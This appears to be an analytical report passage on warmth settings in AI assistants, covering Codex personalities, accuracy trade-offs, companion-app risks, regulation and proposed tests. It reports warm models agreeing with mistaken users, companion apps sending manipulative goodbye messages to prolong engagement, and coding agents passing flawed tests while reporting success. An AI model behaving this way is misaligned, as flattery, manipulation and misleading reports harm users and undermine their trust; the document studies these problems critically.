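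*Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) shows how hard these causes can be to separate. Hollis corresponded with "Andrea", an autistic businesswoman who had a six-month relationship with a Replika companion and lost it to a faulty software update. Hollis describes the relationship in the context of Andrea's loneliness as an autistic person. The companion may have relieved that loneliness for six months, made its return more painful, or both. A single case can show that someone experienced a loss in this way, but not what those six months would have been like without the app.

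Regulators and companies have singled out minors most clearly. The Italian authority's concern about them led to Replika's 2023 update, and Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025. OpenAI says it has introduced age prediction in most markets to identify ChatGPT users under 18. Relational chatbots appeal to vulnerable adolescents, which is a good reason to be careful about offering them the warmest setting but isn't evidence of harm. A lonely teenager might benefit from a kind tone and suffer from a chatbot that encouraged secrecy, and an observer who sees only heavy use can't tell the two apart.

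For people with delusional beliefs, agreement is likely to be more dangerous than warmth. Someone who thinks the neighbours are sending coded signals is worse off with a curt reply that confirms the belief than with a gentle one that doesn't. Warmth still matters indirectly, because the warm models in the Oxford tests lost the most accuracy when users were mistaken or sad. But those tests used quiz questions and single messages, so their scores can't show how large the risk is when a delusion develops over weeks of conversation.

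De Freitas and colleagues also studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Harvard Gazette reports that many apps replied with emotionally manipulative messages that prolonged the conversation, and that users' engagement after the goodbye increased by up to 14 times. Lowering an app's warmth might not stop this, because a cold message can also make people feel guilty. If a company offered a warmth setting but kept such replies, users could control the app's warmth but not its manipulation, which matters more.

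Better observations are possible because companies often release updates in stages, so some users get a new chatbot personality weeks before others. Researchers could survey both groups about their mood, friendships and trust in the chatbot before and during the release. The users still waiting would show what would have happened without the update. Surveying the same people over time would also avoid the problem of a few angry users writing most of the posts.

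### Codex's three personalities

Many people would rather have no warmth from a coding tool. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes, changes and runs programs at a user's request. OpenAI's *Codex app settings* lists three personalities: Friendly, Pragmatic and None. Users can also switch between them mid-session, according to OpenAI's *Config basics*. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Personality System*, gives practical advice on when to use each.

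| Personality | Manner | Where Vaughan recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Warm and encouraging, with more reassurance and background | Unfamiliar code, programming in pairs, live demonstrations |
| Pragmatic | Terse and direct, with few social flourishes | Everyday work on familiar code |
| None | No personality instructions | Automated jobs, and output that another program has to read |

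Warmth can break an automated job. If Codex opens with a cheerful sentence, a program that requires strictly formatted data may fail to read the rest. Vaughan reports that OpenAI added the None option after early users asked for it, one of whom wanted an agent that would not "compliment logs".

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* prints the whole Friendly instruction, a rare view of what a company means by a warmer assistant. The instruction tells the model to care about team morale "as much as code quality". The model should use words like "we" and "let's", affirm progress, often point out other people's strengths and insights, and never be curt or dismissive. If it suspects the user is wrong, it should stay supportive and mention the valid points while explaining its concerns. It should raise hidden risks in a decision gently, as a shared responsibility and "never correction".

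Vaughan describes the personalities as shallow, with no effect on how Codex plans, uses tools or recovers from errors. That may be how OpenAI intends them, but the Friendly instruction goes beyond style because it gives the model two aims of equal weight, and the model will sometimes have to give up a little of one for the other. For example, a programmer who proposes storing passwords as plain text needs to hear that this is a serious mistake. Under the Friendly instruction, the model might compliment the simplicity of the design before giving the warning, and a programmer in a hurry might conclude that the problem is minor.

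The Friendly instruction could also improve trust calibration. It requires the model to pause when a decision has consequences that aren't obvious, check assumptions and explain the trade-offs. It is also meant to make users feel safe asking basic questions, and some of the students in *Invisible Saboteurs* said that friendliness encouraged them to ask. Pragmatic leaves out long explanations unless the user requests them, so a beginner has less to judge an answer by. OpenAI recommends Friendly for newcomers to a project, ambiguous tasks and higher-stakes changes. Explanations are most useful in those cases, but unearned reassurance would also do the most damage there.

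Choosing None removes one paragraph about personality, but that doesn't guarantee a neutral tone. The general prompt that OpenAI suggests to developers still specifies a "friendly coding teammate tone", and the company says it tuned GPT-5.3-Codex's progress messages to sound like a real person working alongside the user.

*Commit graph* (2026), a copy of Codex's change log, shows that at the end of January 2026 the developers made Friendly the default tone for new users and kept existing users on Pragmatic. An entry for 4 February switches the default back to Pragmatic without giving a reason. Vaughan still listed Pragmatic as the default in late March, and OpenAI's later guide, *ChatGPT Codex settings* (2026), describes a choice between a friendly and a direct tone. OpenAI thus settled on a terse default for programmers, although it had given ChatGPT a fairly warm one. Claude Code, a rival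 tool, has output styles, but they aren't a scale of warmth.

If the brief change of default reached users, OpenAI could base a useful study on it. People who installed Codex on 3 February and people who installed it on 5 February were probably much alike, but the first group would have started with Friendly and the second with Pragmatic. OpenAI could compare how often each group accepted code that they later had to undo. Comparing new users with existing ones would be much less informative, because existing users also had more experience. The company's guides contain no such figures for any of the personalities.

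### Which errors a friendly tone can hide

Programmers can check a warm assistant's answers more easily than most users can, because they can run the code it gives them. A misspelt command will stop the code with an error message, however encouraging the assistant is. Like the feedback in the early laboratory experiments, this feedback should keep trust closer to the assistant's real performance.

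Plenty of mistakes survive a test run, however.

| Mistake | What usually brings it to light |
|---|---|
| The program stops as soon as it starts | The first run |
| A report leaves out sales made on the last day of the month | A test of that case, or a puzzled accountant |
| Customers can read each other's invoices by changing a number in the web address | A security review, or an attack |
| The design can't cope with ten times as many users | Growth, perhaps a year later |
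| Advice to stop speaking to a sister was a mistake | Possibly nothing |

The invoice program would look perfect to its author, who sees only the correct invoices. The students in *Invisible Saboteurs*, whose programs ran but worked badly, had a similar problem, though that experiment didn't test warmth.

An invented example illustrates how much testing might limit the damage from a warm tone. Suppose an assistant gets 20 out of 100 answers wrong in programming, and the same number in personal advice. Running the code exposes 12 of the programming errors, leaving 8 that a person can catch only by judgement. In personal advice, a person can catch all 20 only by judgement. Suppose also that people accept half of the errors they can't test when the tone is neutral, and two thirds when it is warm, which is about the effect in the quiz with the warm chatbot.

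| | Errors accepted with a neutral tone | Errors accepted with a warm tone | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 4.0 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Personal advice | 10.0 | 13.3 | 3.3 |

Testing cuts the harm from the warm tone by more than half in this example, but it also makes the assistant look more accurate than it is. After seeing 12 failures in 100, the programmer may think the assistant is right 88% of the time when the true figure is 80%. The errors that testing misses may also be worse than average. One hidden security flaw can affect everyone whose data the program holds, while bad personal advice mostly affects the user and a few people around them.

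The example assumes that people test the code no matter how the assistant sounds. The quiz found no clear effect of warmth on checking, but checking there meant looking something up on the web, which is a different habit from testing a program. Coding agents also often run the tests themselves and report the results. If an agent misinterprets the task, it may write a test with the same error, and the code will pass. A cheerful message that everything works then sounds sincere and matches the test results, which makes it harder for the programmer to doubt. Tests from another source, such as a colleague or a separate security tool, would help regardless of the personality the user had chosen.

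Personal advice is hard to check. Someone who stops speaking to a sister on a chatbot's advice will see what happens afterwards, but not what would have happened otherwise. If things turn out badly, the user may blame the sister rather than the advice. A friend who knows them both could give a second opinion, but the people most attached to a chatbot may be less likely to ask for one.

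## Ways of controlling warmth and the arguments for each

A company that runs an AI assistant can fix one level of warmth for everybody, let users choose freely, cap their choice, vary the warmth with the task, or add limits for users who are young or in distress. It can also combine these approaches, as OpenAI does with a three-level menu in ChatGPT and separate rules for teenagers.

### One level for everybody

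A single level of warmth is much easier to test. ChatGPT's October 2026 menu has seven base styles and four characteristics with three levels each, which makes 567 combinations (7 × 3⁴). Even if only the base style and the warmth level affected accuracy, OpenAI would have to check 21 versions whenever it changed the model. A company that offered only one style could put all its testing effort into one version and tell everybody how often that version is wrong. It would also avoid the problem in Solomon's baseball experiment, where people who chose a program's settings followed more of its advice, both good and bad.

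But when the level is fixed, the company chooses it for the user, usually without showing what the alternatives sound like. The participants in the slider study by Jayasiriwardene and colleagues wanted such different personalities that no single level would have suited them all. Preferences also differ by culture. A user who expects strangers to be formal may find "You've got this" presumptuous, while another may take a formal reply as a snub. Setting one level per country wouldn't solve this, because people who share a language can still want different levels of warmth.

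The company's interests may also differ from the user's. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues suggested that a company that sets its default by user ratings will tend to encourage attachment too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) restates a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps this commitment, and even a sincere company could misjudge what benefits users, because high ratings look like evidence of benefit.

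A defender of the fixed level could reply that the company should choose it by counting errors rather than by ratings, and that anyone who dislikes the result can type "be blunter". Counting errors would address much of the commercial worry. But a level that users can change by asking is in effect a setting without a menu, and it helps only people who know they can ask and can describe the tone they want.

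### A free choice

The main argument for letting users set warmth freely is autonomy. People who use an assistant every day know things about themselves that the company doesn't, and they have to read the replies. For some of them, tone affects whether they can use the assistant at all. Someone who uses a screen reader may have to hear the name of every emoji. Someone who takes words literally may lose the thread in a reply full of cheerful idioms, and someone who dreads official letters may need a patient assistant to finish a benefits form. For these people, choosing from a three-level menu takes less effort than writing an instruction.

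Users who choose a tone may also be choosing an error rate without knowing it. As an illustration, suppose a neutral assistant answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, and its user accepts half of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones. The user then accepts 10 wrong answers and 64 right ones.

In the warm version of this example, the assistant's error rate is 7.43 percentage points higher, the average increase in the Oxford tests of warm models. The user is also more likely to agree, by 0.72 in log-odds for wrong answers and 0.66 for right ones, as in the quiz with the warm chatbot. The user therefore accepts about 67% of wrong answers, up from 50%, and about 89% of right answers, up from 80%.

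| Assistant | Wrong answers given | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20 | 10 | 64 |
| Warm, with the loss of accuracy | 27.4 | about 18.5 | about 64 |
| Warm, with no loss of accuracy | 20 | about 13.5 | about 71 |

When the assistant becomes less accurate, the user accepts more than eight additional wrong answers and almost no additional right ones. The user is more willing to accept right answers, but the assistant gives fewer of them, which offsets this.

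These numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't forecast the effect in any product. The starting rates of 50% and 80% are assumptions. The loss of accuracy and the change in agreement come from different studies, and the quiz's estimate for right answers fell just short of statistical significance. A setting that works through a prompt, as ChatGPT's probably does, may also reduce accuracy less than the fine-tuning that produced the 7.43-point loss.

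The last row shows what a company would gain by keeping warmth from reducing accuracy. Compared with the warm assistant that makes more mistakes, the user accepts five fewer wrong answers and about seven more right ones. Compared with the neutral assistant, the user still accepts more wrong answers, but also accepts roughly two extra right answers for each extra wrong one. This is worthwhile only where mistakes do little harm. On these assumptions, if warmth lowers accuracy by more than about 2.2 points, the extra wrong answers outnumber the extra right ones.

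Supporters of letting users set warmth freely can accept all of this and reply that people often give up some accuracy for comfort. In their view, adults should be allowed to do so if they know how much accuracy they are losing, so the hidden loss is a reason to publish error rates rather than to remove the setting.

An assistant's mistakes also harm people other than the user, since others use the programs and live with the decisions it has helped to shape. People who pick a warmth level on the first evening are choosing when the friendlier version appeals most, so they need a real chance to reconsider.

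### A choice with an upper limit

A company could keep the menu but leave out the warmest levels. The month-long trial suggests that few people would miss them, because engagement peaked below the strongest setting. But attachment peaked at about the same point, so removing only those levels would prevent very little of it. To prevent more, the company would have to remove levels that people enjoy. Adults may reasonably object to that as paternalism, since nobody limits how fond they become of radio presenters or fictional characters.

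A company can limit errors and false claims rather than friendliness itself. It could offer only those warmth levels whose error rate stays within, say, two percentage points of its most accurate level. It could also stop the assistant at every level from claiming to have had a childhood or to have missed the user, because those claims are false even if users welcome them. This would restrict what the company may offer without requiring anyone to judge how much kindness an adult should want. It would also allow more warmth as companies learned to make models warmer without making them more agreeable.

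Some users would get around any limit on warmth by writing their own instructions or switching to a companion app. A limit would protect these determined users less, but most people probably stay within the settings they are given.

Cooler settings need a limit too. In the trial with OpenAI, the neutral voice more often failed to offer support than the engaging one did. OpenAI describes "Less" warmth as keeping the same length and completeness with a more emotionally neutral tone. It describes "More" as sounding more sincere and kind, but doesn't mention completeness. That condition would be more useful for "More", because the evidence of lost accuracy is mostly about warmer models. It might not be enough, though, since the Oxford team based its warm prompt on instructions that also asked for unchanged facts, and accuracy still fell.

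### Warmth that follows the task

An assistant could vary its warmth by task, so that it is warm about a birthday speech and plain about a tax deadline. This limits warmth where a wrong answer does the most harm. In tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini lost almost no accuracy in mathematics when given a prompt of this kind. People in the slider study also wanted different manners for different tasks, which isn't possible with a setting that stays the same for months.

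However, a question can be both emotional and factual. Someone who has found a lump and asks what it could be wants medical information and is also frightened. If the assistant turns formal, the user may feel dismissed or take the change of tone as bad news. A user who has set warmth to "More" might also wonder why the setting has stopped working. And people might come to associate a plain tone with serious subjects and trust plain answers too much. The cold models in the Oxford tests were generally no more accurate than the originals.

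Varying the tone within a reply would address most of this. For the person with the lump, the assistant could first state plainly which signs need a doctor and how soon, then acknowledge that waiting for an appointment is frightening. It would leave out praise for the question and any reassurance that the facts don't support. For a question about savings, it could give the corrected total before the encouragement. Nobody has tested whether this order improves calibration, but misclassifying the question would do little damage, because the user gets the facts and some kindness either way.

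OpenAI's current rules are another reason not to change the tone secretly. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage warning that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". According to the passage, the model should raise overlooked consequences and leave the decision to the user. An assistant that followed it would tell the user that it answers questions about health and money more plainly, and would let the user object.

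### Extra limits for minors and people in distress

Warmth carries more risk for some users. The accuracy gap in the Oxford tests widened when users expressed sadness, and children are less able than adults to judge the trade-off. Companies already treat users differently by age. OpenAI announced principles for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), and it has clarified which "relational interactions" are appropriate for teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes* for August 2026. Anthropic does not allow people under 18 to use Claude and was working on a way to detect underage users, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI updates Model Spec to prioritise teenager safety on ChatGPT*.

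To apply such limits, a company has to find out who is young or distressed, which intrudes on users' privacy. It can ask for proof of age or analyse what people write, including what they have told nobody else. It will also misclassify many people. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 users are in serious distress, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everybody else. It would flag 800 people correctly and 4,950 wrongly, so about 86% of the people flagged would not be in serious distress. If the company kept the results, all 5,750 would have a sensitive label on their accounts.

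Even when that label is right, a cooler tone would be a poor response to it. People who noticed that the assistant became distant whenever they mentioned feeling low would learn not to mention it. In Kirk's trial, people who said goodbye to the coldest AI were the most likely to feel worse afterwards. An adult who has just lost a partner may also have good reasons for choosing the warmest level, and would have little reason to welcome a company taking it away.

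A better approach is to choose protections that do little harm when the company applies them to the wrong person. Someone flagged by mistake loses very little if the flag makes the assistant check its facts more carefully and stop simulating affection while staying kind. A company could apply several of these protections to everyone. It would then need to know a user's age or state of mind only for steps that would be wrong for most people, such as refusing romantic roleplay to minors or referring someone to a crisis line. It can base a referral on what the user has just written, without keeping a record of the user's mental health.

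### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives each instruction one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline, from highest to lowest. The instructions to be warm and to sound by default like a colleague rather than a close friend are guidelines, so the context of a conversation can override them without anybody asking. The rules against lying and sycophancy are one level higher, at the user level, so only an explicit instruction can override them. OpenAI explains that tone can adapt, while truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

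In one example from the document, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. Telling the user that she surely will violates the rules, because it is a white lie told to make the user feel better. It is acceptable for the assistant to express sympathy and say that nobody can predict her answer. The "More" and "Less" settings could therefore differ in how much sympathy the assistant offers, but it should not promise forgiveness under either.

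A separate OpenAI principle comes closest to governing a warmth setting: customisation and personalisation in ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products should never override anything above the guideline level. A warmth setting is a form of customisation, so if choosing "More" makes ChatGPT agree with more false beliefs, the product violates that principle.

In the 2025 document, however, expressing uncertainty is only a guideline, so a tone setting could remove an "I'm not sure" without breaking the rule on customisation. Users need those words to know which answers to doubt, so an assistant that sounded equally sure of everything would make calibration harder even if it never lied.

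OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that the new version rests on five values, including honesty and human agency. The revision drops most of the detailed guidance on style, and Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that style should now follow users' preferences more closely. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found no change in the group of principles that includes the rule on customisation. The revision also removed passages on kindness and on loving humanity, which Mowshowitz regrets because he considers them more than matters of style. The revision therefore gives users more say over how warm the model's tone is, while OpenAI still asks the model to be honest at any tone.

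OpenAI concedes that the models people use don't yet fully meet these aims. It has published tests of how closely its models follow the document, including on sycophancy and truthfulness. Running those tests at each warmth level would show whether the models still follow the rule on customisation when the setting changes.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude and which it uses in training. Anthropic says it wants Claude to hold high standards of honesty. Amanda Askell, one of the lead authors, says in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that telling people something hard to hear is a way of showing care, provided it isn't harsh. On that view, correcting someone gently is part of being warm. Claude has no warmth control, so Anthropic has no warmth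 levels to compare.

### What the law says

California and China regulate humanlike chatbots, but their rules address attachment and crises, not adjustable warmth. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. A general assistant could well fall under the law, since some people use one for company. Setting its warmth to "Less" probably wouldn't change that, because the definition depends on what the system can do. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025) also notes this focus on capability.

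Operators under the California law must have a published protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to an AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, this was the first law on companion chatbots to include protections designed for minors. The law doesn't mention a warmth setting.

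China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through them article by article and lists no duty concerning a warmth setting. The closest provision bans "excessively catering to users", inducing emotional dependency and damaging users' real relationships. A company could break that rule by offering a very warm setting that had those effects, even if the user chose it. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and minors must use a separate mode with time limits.

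China's rules require companies to know more about their users than California's do. California's extra duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age, and ZwillGen expects app store signals to be one of the main ways operators learn it. An age signal reveals much less than a record of someone's moods. Chinese providers must collect the user's age and a guardian's or emergency contact, look for signs of excessive dependence, and respond to extreme emotions with calming content. If a user's life appears to be in danger, they must notify the guardian or emergency contact. This could save a life, but it could also reveal the crisis to a relative who caused it. The Chinese rules do limit what providers may share with others and what sensitive information they may use for training.

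China's rules also exclude services that involve no ongoing emotional interaction, such as question answering and work assistants. This makes sense if dependency is the concern, but people ask those services for facts about medicines and money. Neither set of rules covers how often an assistant is wrong at different levels of warmth, so a company could obey both and still sell a warm setting that gave seven more wrong answers in every 100.

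### Requirements that a company could test

The first requirement is to measure accuracy at every level, under the conditions where warm models did worst. The company would also record whether the assistant admits uncertainty and notices distress, since a cool level might do worse on one and a warm level on the other. This isn't a large job. If one level is wrong 20% of the time and another 22%, testing about 6,500 questions at each level would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a gap of 7.43 points would take only about 500. The company would have to repeat the test with each new model, because the effect of a warm prompt varies between models.

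Next, users need a plain notice beside the menu that gives any difference between the levels in numbers, such as "In our tests, More gave 3 extra wrong answers in every 100." With only a general warning that warmth may affect quality, people wouldn't know what to worry about or how much. The levels also need careful names and descriptions. OpenAI's description of "More" as sounding "more sincere" could lead users to think that the warmer answer is also more honest.

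The company can also test the notice on people by showing it to a random half of a group, giving everyone the same mix of right and wrong answers, and counting how many of each they accept. The notice works if the people who see it accept fewer wrong answers than the others do and about as many right ones. If they accept fewer of both, the notice has only made them more suspicious, and a tool for checking individual answers might help them more.

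Finally, users should be able to reverse their choice easily and completely. ChatGPT makes this easy, since a user can return to "Default" from the same menu. The reset may not be complete, though, because the setting works alongside custom instructions and saved memories, and either could keep replies warm afterward. To check, the company could compare replies from accounts that used "More" for a month and then returned to "Default" with replies from accounts that never changed the setting. If the reset is complete, raters who don't know which accounts the replies came from should do no better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

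Users also have to remember that they can change the setting back. After a month, when the novelty would have worn off, the assistant could show them two answers to one of their recent questions, one at the current warmth level and one at another, along with the error rate for each level, and ask which level they want from then on.
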